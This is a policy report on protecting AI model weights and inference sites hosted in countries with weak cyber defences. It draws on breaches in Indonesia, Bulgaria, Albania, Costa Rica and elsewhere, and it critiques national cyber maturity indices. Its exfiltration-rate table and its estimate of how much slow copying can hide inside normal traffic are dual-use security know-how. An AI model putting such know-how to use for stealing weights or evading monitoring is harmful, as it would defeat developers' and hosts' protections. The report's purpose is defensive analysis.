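# Securing AI Model Weights and Inference Infrastructure in Countries with Weak Cyber Defences

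## What has to be protected, and what makes a host country weakly defended?

AI developers and their customers increasingly run AI models in data centres outside the developer's country. To answer users' requests, a data centre has to hold a working copy of the model, so each new site is one more place where an intruder could copy the model, alter it or shut it down. The likelihood depends partly on the company running the machines and partly on the host country. Some countries that want AI data centres struggle to keep intruders out of their own ministries' computer networks.

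The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, began a series of papers on foreign AI data centres in August 2026. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that companies already build such infrastructure abroad, and asks "which assets and workloads can be located in which jurisdictions" and under what conditions. It is a scoping paper and leaves the answer to later papers. It considers the question from the standpoint of American national security, but a ministry that loads its citizens' tax records into a model at the same site also needs those records protected.

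### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learned during training. To produce a reply, the computer converts the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. In *Security*, a talk on data centre security, Thiergart (2025) described weights as massive matrices (tables of numbers), which developers keep mostly in data centres and sometimes on researchers' laptops.

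A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 200-gigabyte file that fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies the file can use the model, and train it further, from the first day. The thief still needs chips to run it, and does not automatically get the training methods, which Thiergart treats as a separate target because a few lines of code can reveal them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced models, therefore slightly overstates what the thief gains when it equates access to the file with having trained the model oneself, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

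A developer has no remedy for stolen weights comparable to changing a stolen password. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a website hosting an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can take down its own copy but not the copies people have already saved. The developer of a closed-weight model, whose weights are meant to stay secret, likewise cannot recall a stolen copy. The thief can retrain that copy until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and the developer can neither monitor its use nor correct it.

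The loss of stolen weights is permanent, but the thief's advantage shrinks with time. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model of given ability about every eight months. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Theft therefore matters most for models well ahead of anything free to download, and for those whose abilities would be dangerous if malicious actors got them even a few months early.

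### How an inference site works

Engineers use the word inference for running a trained model to answer requests. During training the weights keep changing and stay in a few closely managed clusters of machines. A finished version is fixed, and developers copy it to many data centres, often ones that they do not own. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, describe how such a service loads and uses its weights. With delivery and updates added, the sequence runs as follows:

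1. The developer sends a copy of the weights to the site.
2. The operator, meaning the company or ministry that runs the machines, keeps the file in the site's storage, ready for restarts and for extra machines.
3. At start-up a server reads the file into its own memory and passes it to the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. A large model spreads over many chips joined by fast links.
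4. Users' requests arrive. For each one the chips read the weights again and compute a reply, leaving the weights as they were.
5. To update the model, the developer sends a new file, or an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights that loads on top of the existing model.

The weights stay in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs, and a single copy may answer millions of requests. An intruder who failed to intercept the file on its way in therefore has many more chances to steal it. Jain and colleagues point out that the developer controls the software on the rented machines but not the machines themselves, and that other tenants may share the network around them. The update channel is also a risk, because anyone who can write to it can serve users a different model.

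### Assets and harms

For the developer of a closed-weight model, the base weights are the most valuable thing at the site. If the base model is open-weight, there is nothing to gain by stealing it, and the value lies in what the customer has added. A bank or ministry may fine-tune the model on its own records, and the resulting weights can retain pieces of those records. *Cross-Border Data Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on personal data protected by EU law and then deployed in a country with weaker laws, where the stored weights provide a way to obtain the data.

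Sites may also hold evaluation data, meaning the questions, answer keys and results that testers use to measure a model's abilities, including dangerous ones. User data consists of requests, replies and uploaded documents. The service itself also needs protection, because thieves can sell access to an expensive model.

An attacker can steal these assets, tamper with them or stop the service. Nearly all of this was involved in two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a Californian firm that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October, the company discovered that intruders had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Later that month, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines and ran their own workload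 on those machines.

The theft affected several kinds of asset. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's finding that the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts (secrets are passwords and access keys). Arghire's *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that Notion, a maker of workplace software, told its customers that the attackers had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces. According to 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence that prompts or replies had leaked from its inference service. Both statements can be true, because Notion also used Fireworks for sorting jobs that analysed how its customers use AI, and the transcripts may have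 come from those stored datasets rather than live traffic. An operator that deletes every request after answering it can still hold the same text elsewhere.

A key stolen from Fireworks started a chain of intrusions that reached one of its customers, Cursor, which makes a programming tool. On 29 October the attackers planted a doctored copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, exposing up to 5,000 developers to an attempted backdoor (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). The attackers replaced a trusted file at the point where users download it, and the same method would work on model weights. Altered weights could be harder to notice, and Thiergart warns of covert sabotage that at first has only a gradual effect. Open-weight models need protection from tampering as much as closed ones do, because publishing the weights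 doesn't guarantee that a particular site is running the published version.

Some attackers use the service at the victim's expense without stealing the model files. Google's investigators call this LLMjacking. Greig reports that they found fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals reaching $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off access.

An attack or the response to it can cut off service. Fireworks suspended some upload and download functions while it tightened its defences, and Notion switched off the feature that had relied on Fireworks. Physical damage can stop far more at once. Brookings notes that knocking out cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, and Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026.

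### The record on weight theft

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The Fireworks case now qualifies that finding, because 杨 lists unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers among the data the intruders accessed. These weights presumably came from training jobs still in progress, since Fireworks trains models for customers as well as running them. No public account shows that the intruders obtained a usable model, and no developer has confirmed the theft of a finished leading model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July breach at the largest platform for sharing models. That breach involved internal datasets and credentials, and the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

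The Fireworks intruders, at least in the first breach, also belonged to a financially motivated criminal group. According to 杨, they wanted to steal access to models and resell it. They reached customers' weights even though they were not a state actor and apparently were not looking for weights in particular.

The almost empty record of weight theft may not be reassuring, because it is consistent both with theft being rare and with victims seldom noticing it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may not know that its weights have been stolen. A foreign intelligence service has no reason to announce a success, and a company that discovers a theft may prefer to keep quiet. Thieves have taken related material. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, and Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip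 design.

### Reasons for hosting models abroad

Given these risks, a developer could keep every copy of the weights in its home country and serve users worldwide from there, but distant users would wait longer for responses. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, so a data centre 10,000 kilometres away adds at least a tenth of a second to every exchange. People notice that delay in a spoken conversation, but not in a task that takes an AI agent an hour. According to Brookings, serving users from nearby also lowers bandwidth costs.

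Law is another reason. Some governments require certain data to stay in the country, and many customers want the same by contract. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on inference, finds that the large providers already sell regional processing, although Anthropic's own setting offered only a choice between the United States and the whole world. Governments often want sovereignty as well as local storage. *Beyond Training* separates three meanings of sovereignty in computing: the territory where the machines are, the nationality of the company that provides the service, and the nationality of the chip maker. A government that invites an American cloud company to install Nvidia chips in its capital gains sovereignty only in the first sense, because the provider and the chip maker are both American.

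Energy and money also draw data centres abroad. Connecting a large data centre to the American grid can take years in some regions, and several states are considering moratoriums on new ones. Brookings notes that the United States still has one of the fastest times to power in the world, so the case for building abroad rests on the scale of demand. The Gulf states offer cheap energy, quick permits and sovereign wealth funds. Egan describes agreements made in May 2025 for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and for more than $80 billion of cross-border investment with Saudi Arabia. The parties were still working out the security measures when Egan wrote.

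These reasons put different assets at risk. Meeting response-time needs and data laws requires finished models near their users, and a modest model is often enough. Cheap energy also attracts training, because training can be done almost anywhere. This brings unfinished weights, datasets and research code to the site. Egan proposes keeping the training of the most advanced models in the United States and its closest allies, and supplying other partners with computing power below the level needed for that training.

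### Operator, building and host state

The security of a data centre abroad depends on three layers, usually controlled by different parties. The operator manages accounts, software, staff and monitoring. The building, which may belong to a landlord, provides doors, guards, cabling, cooling and back-up power. The host state, the country where the data centre is located, supplies the law, the police and the public networks.

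A weakly defended host state is one that fails to supply the protection an operator cannot produce alone. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to establish what that protection includes. They conclude that AI companies face state attackers beyond the means of any single firm, and that governments should share secret intelligence about threats, adapt staff vetting to AI work, set up channels for reporting incidents and deter foreign states from theft and sabotage. Some of the writers work for or own firms that sell AI security, as the paper discloses, and its rankings record opinion, not measured effect. On secret intelligence, however, Bengio and colleagues make the same point. For a data centre abroad, five failures matter most:

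- No capable national team takes reports of a breach, warns other likely victims and helps to remove the intruder.
- Employers cannot get reliable background checks, so an operator hires technicians and guards without knowing who else pays them.
- Police and courts rarely pursue computer crime, and a caught insider risks little more than the job.
- Intruders or officials can get into the telephone and internet carriers, or the power supply fails often.
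- Ministries that use the model have poor security themselves. Someone who takes over an official's account enters as a legitimate customer and can read whatever that account can read.

Weak defence is a matter of degree. Gekker and colleagues list most of their measures as work still to do, so even rich states fall short. A state's ability to defend systems is also separate from its intentions. A state with excellent cyber defences may use its own laws to make an operator disclose data, a power that Brookings notes even close allies have. A friendly government may have no interest in the data but be unable to keep others out.

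A well-defended operator can work in a weakly defended country. A large cloud company brings its own hardware and guards, monitors the site from abroad and encrypts the traffic that leaves it. But it cannot arrest anyone, search police files on a job applicant or rebuild the national grid. Operators in well-defended countries can also be breached. Fireworks is in California, with access to capable police and to Palo Alto Networks, the security firm it called in, but intruders still got in through stolen credentials and a supplier's cloud.

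## How have weakly defended government systems been breached?

Few thefts of model weights are on record, so the best evidence about host states with weak cyber defences comes from breaches of ordinary government systems. None of the cases below involved an AI model, but they show how intruders got into poorly defended networks, how long they went unnoticed, and what happened when several bodies shared responsibility for one system. One case concerns commercial data-centre operators, because AI developers working abroad may well rent space from them.

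### Indonesia, 2024

Indonesia requires its public bodies to keep their data in a national data centre. While the permanent centre was under construction, the communications ministry used three temporary ones. On 20 June 2024, criminals attacked the one in Surabaya with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key.

No full technical account of how the intruders got in has appeared. Stratsea's *Indonesia's Cybersecurity Disaster* (2024), a policy commentary, criticises the centre for a weak password and for not requiring a second proof of identity (multi-factor authentication). Antara's *Menkominfo jelaskan kronologi serangan siber PDNS 2* (2024) reports the minister's account to parliament of what happened next. At about 23:15 on 17 June, someone began trying to disable Windows Defender, the built-in antivirus program. At 00:54 on 20 June,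 the intruders started installing malicious files, deleting system files and stopping services, and Defender crashed a minute later.

The intruders were therefore active for at least two days before they did any visible damage. *A Strike at the Heart of Our National Data* (2024), an editorial in the Indonesian magazine Tempo, states that the national cyber agency found the tampering on 17 June, in time to act. But the minister's wording suggests that investigators found it only after the ransomware was discovered.

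Published counts of the victims range from "more than 200" to 347. The minister's figures account for most of the difference. The attack disrupted 239 agencies, and another 43 escaped because they kept only backup copies in Surabaya. Many reports give the total with data there, 282, as the number disrupted. The minister's breakdown of the 239 by agency type adds up to 241. Tempo doesn't explain its figure of 347.

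The attackers demanded $8 million, and the government refused to pay, according to ABC News' *Indonesia says a cyberattack has compromised its data center*. Only about 2% of the data had a backup. TechRadar's *Indonesia president orders audit of government data centers* reports that backups were optional and that many agencies skipped them, some for lack of money. The ministry had awarded a contract for backups in 2022, but Tempo's editorial raises the suspicion that the contractor did not do the work.

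Four parties shared responsibility for the site. The ministry owned and regulated the centre, and Telkomsigma, a subsidiary of the state telephone company, operated it. The cyber agency set security standards, but Stratsea found that the ministry had not involved the cyber agency in developing the temporary centres. The agencies that stored their data there were required to use the centre and had no control over its defences. After the attack, the ministry and the cyber agency blamed those agencies for not making backups, while Telkomsigma maintained that its system had been adequate.

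Airport immigration desks recovered quickly after the government moved their data to Amazon Web Services, the security association ASIS International reported. Other services took weeks. By 13 July the government had restored 86 of them, and Tempo's *86 Public Services in Indonesia Have Been Restored* (2024) describes a procedure that quarantined and scanned the affected data before returning it to users. The attackers had already released the decryption key for free on 3 July. The president ordered an audit, and the government planned to make backups compulsory. A director-general lost his job, and Fulcrum's *Indonesia's National Data Centre Ransomware Attack* calls him the fall guy for the minister.

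### Bulgaria, 2021 to 2026

Bulgaria's Ministry of Innovation and Digital Transformation has said that from 2021 intruders had access to the infrastructure through which state institutions exchange information, and that they moved between parts of it. The government has not explained how they got in. *Spies Spent Five Years Inside Bulgaria's Government, Taking 130 GB* (2026), from the news digest ThreatRoundup, notes that the authorities have published no technical findings, so other governments cannot check their own networks for the same intruders.

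The intruders had access until August 2026. By then they had copied more than 130 gigabytes of documents, including cabinet papers, reports and letters between ministries, according to The Straits Times' *Bulgaria uncovers five-year cyberespionage operation* (2026). The minister, Ivan Vassilev, put this at 62 million pages. The page count is probably a conversion from gigabytes, since it works out at about two kilobytes a page, roughly the size of a page of plain text. CP24's *Bulgaria uncovers 'longest and largest' recorded cyber spying operation against state* (2026) likewise describes the data as "equivalent to" that many pages. The ministry has so far found no sign that the intruders took citizens' personal data.

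A new national monitoring system led to the discovery. The ministry admits that its older defences did not work as one system and so missed the intruders for years. It believes that without the new system the spying would probably have stayed hidden indefinitely. The ministry has reason to praise its own purchase, but the earlier gap was real. BTA's *National System Integrator Begins Upgrade of Bulgaria's Cybersecurity System with US Support* reports that the state's monitoring centre covered only selected ministries before the upgrade. In January 2025 a separate, much more visible attack stopped the computer systems of the country's administrative courts. BTA's *Cyber Attack Disrupts Information System of Supreme Administrative Court and Administrative Courts* (2025) reports that work on a national security architecture was only beginning then. The spies had by then been inside for more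 than three years, and nobody found them during the response to that attack.

Sources differ on when the breach was discovered. The Straits Times dates the first suspicious activity to August. The national cybersecurity coordinator, in Duma's *Хакери източили за 5 години над 62 милиона страници държавни документи* (2026), says the first alert came on 23 June, when the cybersecurity centre learned of an anomaly in one body's network. Technical analysis then showed that the intruders had compromised many institutions. Both dates may be right if the June alert led to the wider finding in August. The government announced the breach on 5 August in a notice of a few sentences, which appears in Mediapool's *Държавата откри, че административни мрежи са хаквани с години* of the same date and in BTA's *Government Uncovers Apparent Years-Long Breach of Administrative Networks* (2026). The size of the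 loss became public on 18 November.

Nobody has publicly identified the spies. Vassilev spoke of several international groups and said there was no conclusive link to a foreign government. Bozhidar Bozhanov, a former e-government minister now in parliament, argued in Mediapool's *Божидар Божанов* (2026) that spying for so long implies state funding. That is plausible, since five years of government correspondence is worth more to an intelligence service than to a criminal, but he infers it only from how long the spying lasted.

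The clean-up involved two ministries, three intelligence and security services, the police, the agency for e-government infrastructure and a state-owned IT company, which suggests how many organisations shared responsibility for the network's security. They worked out how far the intruders had spread, isolated the affected systems, cut the intruders' connections, and then closed off all the unauthorised access they had found. The ministry has tightened access controls and promised 90 days of closer monitoring. It has also asked prosecutors to examine how institutions failed to notice the intrusion.

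### Albania, 2021 to 2022

The FBI and the American cyber agency CISA published a joint account of the Albanian case in September 2022, with far more technical detail than Bulgaria has released. Iranian state hackers entered through an internet-facing server running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. They used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in 2019, so installing the update would have blocked that route.

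The hackers stayed for about 14 months. They gained an email administrator's powers, searched mailboxes and copied between 3 and 20 gigabytes of mail. In July 2022 they encrypted files and then ran a program that wipes disks. Microsoft, which investigated for the government, estimated that the wiping affected less than a tenth of the systems. The government still had to shut down its online services, and it had recently closed many of the counters where citizens could have applied in person.

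A government agency, AKSHI, ran Albania's central systems. Defenders discovered the Iranian intrusion because the hackers began destroying things. If the hackers had wanted only to read email, they might have gone on doing so. Albania broke off relations with Iran in September, and within days a second attack with similar methods disrupted the computers at its border crossings. American military specialists came to search the networks. Prosecutors sought house arrest for five government IT officials, whom they accused of failing to check the system's security and update its antivirus software.

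### Costa Rica, 2022

In April 2022 a member of Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, logged in to the finance ministry's network with a stolen password for its VPN, the encrypted connection that staff use to work remotely. Within about five days of that login, the gang had obtained administrators' passwords, spread to other machines and copied about 672 gigabytes of data. It then encrypted the ministry's systems. The security firm AdvIntel later reconstructed the attack from Conti's own communications.

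Conti announced the attack itself, as ransomware gangs do, and demanded $10 million and later $20 million from Costa Rica's government. The government refused, and the gang published nearly all of the files. The finance ministry ran its own tax and customs systems, and when they failed, importers and exporters had to go back to paper. The attack spread to other public bodies, and in May a new president declared a national emergency. Three weeks later another gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals, and the fund switched off its digital patient records. The fund had not had enough time since the declaration to close its own security gaps. In 2023 the United States promised $25 million, partly to build a central monitoring centre like the one that later detected the intruders in Bulgaria.

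### The African Union headquarters

China paid for the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, and Chinese contractors built it and installed its computer network. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the servers had sent data to Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m., from the building's opening in 2012 until January 2017. If so, the attackers didn't have to break in, because they had access through the equipment from the start. Union technicians reportedly noticed that the network was busiest when the offices were empty.

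Le Monde's report that China had spied on the African Union relied on unnamed sources inside the organisation. China called the report absurd, and the head of the Union's commission said he had seen no evidence of spying. But Le Monde also reported that the Union had bought its own servers, encrypted its communications and turned down a Chinese offer to configure the new machines.

The African Union was breached again after it replaced its servers. Reuters reported in December 2020, citing an internal memo, that another group of suspected Chinese hackers had been copying video from the headquarters' security cameras. Japanese specialists alerted the Union. This time the hackers sent the footage out during working hours, when heavy network traffic made the transfers harder to spot.

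### Customer logins at Asian data-centre operators

Private operators have made similar mistakes. In February 2023 Bloomberg and the security firm Resecurity reported that hackers had stolen logins belonging to about 2,000 customers of two large data-centre companies, GDS of Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres of Singapore. The customers included some of the world's biggest technology companies and banks. Resecurity believed the hackers got in through weaknesses in customer-service software.

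The logins gave access to customer support websites. At some data centres, customers can use these sites to book visits or have local technicians work on their machines, so a stolen password may help someone get into the building. Resecurity also found logins for GDS's network of more than 30,000 security cameras, many with passwords such as "admin".

Resecurity first warned the companies, which house other organisations' computers, in 2021. The companies made customers change their passwords in January 2023, around the time a seller offered the collection on a criminal forum. Bloomberg reported that the hackers had used the logins to enter at least five customers' accounts. Both operators denied that the theft endangered customers' own systems, and no one has shown that it did. Even so, stolen passwords apparently stayed valid for more than a year after the first warning.

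### Namibia, 2024 to 2026

In September 2026, Namibia's defence ministry became the country's fourth state institution to be hacked in 21 months. Experts interviewed in *Attacks expose weak govt cyber protections, experts say* (van der Walt, 2026) blamed outdated systems and human error. At the start of that period, in December 2024, a ransomware gang stole a reported 626 gigabytes of data from Telecom Namibia, the state-owned telephone company, and published customers' records after the company refused to pay.

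Little is publicly known about how the attackers got into the defence ministry's systems or how long they stayed. The series of attacks matters more here than any single one because each institution had the earlier cases as a warning. A foreign data centre in Namibia might also depend on the state telephone company for some of its connections and on the defence ministry for protection against physical threats.

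### The stolen data compared with model files

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, is a 35-gigabyte file. The 130 gigabytes taken from Bulgaria is more than three times that size. Spread over five years, the Bulgarian theft averaged about 71 megabytes a day, while Conti averaged about 134 gigabytes a day in Costa Rica. The table shows how long it would take to copy various files at each rate.

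| File | Size | Time at Bulgaria's average rate | Time at Costa Rica's average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter with 100 million weights, 16 bits each | 0.2 GB | 3 days | 2 minutes |
| Model with 70 billion weights, 4 bits each | 35 GB | 16 months | 6 hours |
| Model with 70 billion weights, 16 bits each | 140 GB | 5 years | 1 day |
| Model with a trillion weights, 4 bits each | 500 GB | 19 years | 4 days |

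These averages don't show the fastest rate either group could have reached. Bulgaria's intruders may have copied in bursts, and Conti spent part of its five days exploring. Still, at the Bulgarian average rate, the largest models would be out of date long before a thief finished copying them. Even at that rate, a thief could copy medium-sized models and adapters.

Theft at the slow rate is also easy to hide. If an inference site sends out a million replies a day, each about 1,000 words or six kilobytes, its ordinary traffic is six gigabytes a day, and stealing 71 megabytes a day would add about 1%. Theft at Conti's rate would increase the site's outgoing traffic more than twentyfold. Even simple monitoring should catch that, provided someone is watching and has the authority to cut the connection.

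### Which failures would recur at an AI site

Of the weaknesses behind these breaches, stolen and weak passwords apply most directly to AI systems. Conti used them to get into Costa Rica's finance ministry, and Fireworks AI lost customers' data the same way. An operator separate from the ministry can protect its own administrators' accounts, but it can't stop a ministry employee from losing a password to a thief. If that employee manages models, the thief may be able to copy a fine-tuned model as well as read documents.

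A lack of monitoring would do as much harm at an AI site as it did in Sofia. An operator can monitor the site from abroad without waiting for the host state to build a national system, but it would see only its own network and would miss spies inside the ministry that uses the model.

Responsibility could be even less clear at an AI site than it was in Indonesia, where four parties argued over one building. An AI site may involve a model developer, a cloud company, a landlord, a local telephone company and several ministries as customers, and any of them could assume that another was checking the logs. The contract should name who checks the logs and who can shut the service down at night without asking permission.

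A lack of backups would matter less for the base model, since the developer can send another copy. Adapters, fine-tuned models and uploaded records may exist only at the site, and a ransomware attack could destroy them as one did the files in Surabaya. Because every backup is another copy that someone could steal, it is safer to keep no local backup of a closed-weight model and reload it from the developer. An encrypted copy of a ministry's own adapter in a second location is worth the added risk.

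A separate operator would avoid some of these failures. The hackers who breached Albania's government came in through an old document server and moved on to email. They could not have reached a data centre by that route if it had its own accounts and no direct link to the government network. Indonesia's immigration service is modest evidence that a separate operator helps. It recovered on Amazon's servers, which may still have been in Indonesia, while other agencies were waiting.

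An outside operator does not guarantee security, though. Telkomsigma was a company separate from the ministry, but the Surabaya centre still lacked multi-factor authentication. At the African Union, if Le Monde's account is right, the breach came through the outside supplier. The benefit depends on the operator's competence, whom it answers to, and whether its systems are really separate from the state's.

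### The breaches nobody knows about

As with weight theft, researchers can study only the breaches that someone discovered and disclosed, and these are not a fair sample. Ransomware attacks are over-represented because the gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid, and spying operations still under way are missing. The intrusions in Bulgaria and, reportedly, at the African Union each lasted about five years before defenders noticed, and Albania's came to light only when the hackers turned destructive.

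A country that gets better at detecting breaches can even look worse in the public record. Bulgaria now has one of Europe's most embarrassing known breaches because it installed a system that could detect the breach and then published the result. A neighbour with the same intruders but no such system would appear not to have been breached.

Rich countries with strong cyber agencies are breached too. *June in cyberspace*, from Estonia's cyber authority RIA, mentions an investigation into the compromise of Tchap, the French state's messaging service. In November 2026 Security Affairs, the news site that published Paganini's *Bulgaria Discovers Massive Government Breach After Five Years of Undetected Spying* (2026), also carried reports of hacks at the European Commission and the Austrian foreign ministry, and of a possible breach of an FBI database. Large, wealthy governments attract more attackers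 and have more systems to attack, so a simple count of incidents would be unfair to them as well.

Nobody knows how many attempts each government faced or how many intrusions it missed, so these cases cannot give a breach rate for any country. They are better evidence of how breaches happen. A developer considering a host country can use them to ask specific questions, such as who would notice 71 megabytes leaving the network every day and how soon a stolen password would stop working.

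## Can national cyber maturity scores tell which countries are safe hosts?

Breach counts omit undetected breaches, so a developer comparing two host countries can look both countries up in a cyber maturity index, which scores a state's cybersecurity laws, institutions and capacities. Three assessments cover much of the world. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, publishes the Global Cybersecurity Index. The e-Governance Academy in Estonia runs the National Cyber Security Index, and a research centre at Oxford University maintains the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model.

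### How the assessments work

ITU published the fifth and newest edition of its index on 12 September 2024. ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) schedules data collection for August to December 2026 and the report, tentatively, for late 2027. Until then, anyone using the index relies on answers from 2023 and 2024, which are already two or three years old.

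ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) scores countries on five pillars, each worth 20 points: legal, technical, organisational, capacity development (training, education and awareness campaigns) and cooperation. Each government chooses an official, who answers 83 questions, one of them unscored, and supports each answer with a document, web address or photograph. ITU staff check that the evidence fits the question. A measure in place earns 1, a partial one 0.5 and a missing one 0. ITU takes a weighted average of the scores in each pillar, multiplies it by 20 and adds the five results.

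The index's weights are averages of recommendations from 140 experts. About 90% of the experts worked for governments or regulators, according to ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). If all 82 scored questions had equal weight, each would be worth about 1.2 points, and a country could miss four and still reach the top tier, which starts at 95 points. The lower tiers start at 85, 55, 20 and 0.

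Of the 194 countries in the fifth edition, 152 returned the questionnaire. ITU researched the others from public sources and sent each government a draft to correct. It keeps the evidence confidential, so outsiders can see a country's points but not the documents behind them. No country may dispute another's score.

The e-Governance Academy, by contrast, accepts only public evidence. A government gets no points for a crisis plan it keeps secret, according to the academy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The index has 49 indicators, grouped into 12 capacities, and each indicator is worth a fixed number of points. A country's score is the percentage of available points it earned. Government officials, outside contributors or academy staff submit the evidence, and the academy has at least two experts review it. The academy dates each country's entry separately and updates it when someone supplies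 new evidence, rather than publishing yearly editions. The current method, version 3.0, has applied since December 2023.

Oxford's model, last revised in 2021, covers five dimensions: policy and strategy, culture in society, knowledge and skills, law, and standards and technologies. These divide into 23 factors with almost 800 indicators, according to slides from GCSCC, the Oxford centre. Reviewers consult a wide range of organisations in the country and place each factor, or each part of one, at one of five stages: start-up, formative, established, strategic or dynamic. The model produces no overall number. OCSC, an Australian centre that also carries out these reviews, describes start-up as an ad hoc approach and dynamic as the ability to adapt to changing circumstances. GCSCC's *The CMM* explains that a country reaches a stage only when it can show evidence for every indicator in it. On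 the ITU index, by contrast, a strong pillar can make up for a weak one.

All three depend heavily on information that governments supply. The European Union's own index, ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Index* (2024), has the same limitation because most of its data came from national authorities.

### One score, step by step

The e-Governance Academy lists every indicator in its country entries, so anyone can recompute a score. Indonesia's entry (e-Governance Academy, 2023) is dated 28 April 2023, about 14 months before the ransomware attack on the national data centre in Surabaya. The method then had 46 indicators worth a total of 77 points. Indonesia scored 3, 2, 6, 1, 1, 6, 8, 4, 4, 3, 7 and 4 points in the 12 capacities, for a total of 49, or 63.64% of the points available.

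The table shows the same calculation for the three other countries whose governments suffered serious breaches.

| Capacity (points available) | Indonesia, Apr 2023 | Bulgaria, Sep 2021 | Costa Rica, Nov 2022 | Albania, Oct 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy development (7) | 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Threat analysis and information (5) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Education and professional development (9) | 6 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
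| Contribution to global cybersecurity (6) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Protection of digital services (5) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Protection of essential services (6) | 6 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Electronic identity and trust services (9) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Protection of personal data (4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Incident response (6) | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Crisis management (5) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fight against cybercrime (9) | 7 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
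| Military cyber operations (6) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total (77)** | **49** | **57** | **38** | **48** |
| **Score (%)** | **63.64** | **74.03** | **49.35** | **62.34** |

Only Indonesia's entry clearly predates the breach. Bulgaria's dates from the year the spies got in, and the other two appeared three to six months after the attacks became public. Those two still give a fair picture of what each country had on paper, because most of their evidence is laws and decrees from before the attacks.

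Countries earn points for some things that hardly matter to a data centre. Indonesia scored 0 out of 1 on the indicator for a binding security standard for public-sector digital services. A doctoral programme in cybersecurity would have earned it 2 points. Adopting the standard would have raised its overall score by only 1.3 percentage points, although weak basic security was one of the main criticisms of the Surabaya centre.

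Indonesia got full marks for protecting essential services because of a 2022 presidential regulation that lists government administration among eight strategic sectors and requires yearly evidence of security measures. Two years later, the government's data centre still lacked multi-factor authentication.

### The scores before the breaches

ITU's index was even less useful as a warning about Indonesia. The latest edition available at the time of the attack was the fourth, which ITU published in 2021 using data from 2020.

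| Country | ITU score, fourth edition (2020 data) | ITU tier, fifth edition (2023–2024 data) |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 94.9 | 1 |
| Bulgaria | 67.4 | 3 |
| Costa Rica | 67.5 | 3 |
| Albania | 64.3 | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 99.5 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 98.1 | 1 |
| Malaysia | 98.1 | 1 |
| India | 97.5 | 1 |
| Kenya | 81.7 | 1 |

ITU placed Indonesia in its top tier 12 weeks after the country's breach. This followed ITU's rules, because the questions cover whether measures exist, so a missing backup does not affect the score for having a law. A developer who checked the tier in October 2024 would still have found Indonesia described as a role model while its government was auditing its data centres.

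The five hosts and would-be hosts in the lower half of the table are also in the top tier, so the tier cannot help a developer choose among them. ITU warns in its report that fixed score boundaries may leave more and more countries in the top tier, with less to distinguish them. It calculates that 30 countries would have reached the top tier in the fourth edition, compared with 46 in the fifth.

Some of the placings are hard to reconcile with treating the tiers as security grades. Bangladesh, Pakistan and Tanzania are in the top tier, so a developer that chose hosts by tier would prefer them to Canada, Israel and Switzerland (second tier), New Zealand (third) and Argentina (fourth).

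The two indices also disagree about Indonesia. The academy's index placed the country among the three lowest-scoring G20 members before its breach (Annur, 2022, *Indonesia Ranks Third Lowest in Cybersecurity Index Among G20 Nations*). By 2025 it ranked 84th of 136 countries with 47.50 points, down from 48th with 63.64 in 2023 (The Jakarta Post, 2026, *Indonesia tumbles in cybersecurity ranking*). Some of that fall may be due to changes the academy made to the indicators, their weights and their criteria between the two dates, rather than to events in Indonesia.

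A developer using the Estonian index would therefore have been more cautious about Indonesia, and less cautious about Bulgaria, than one using ITU's. The academy gave Bulgaria the highest score of the four breached countries and full marks for incident response, while ITU placed it far below Indonesia. Bulgaria had all three things for which the e-Governance Academy (2021) gave incident-response marks (a national response team, a legal duty to report incidents and an official contact point for other countries), but it still failed to detect the spies.

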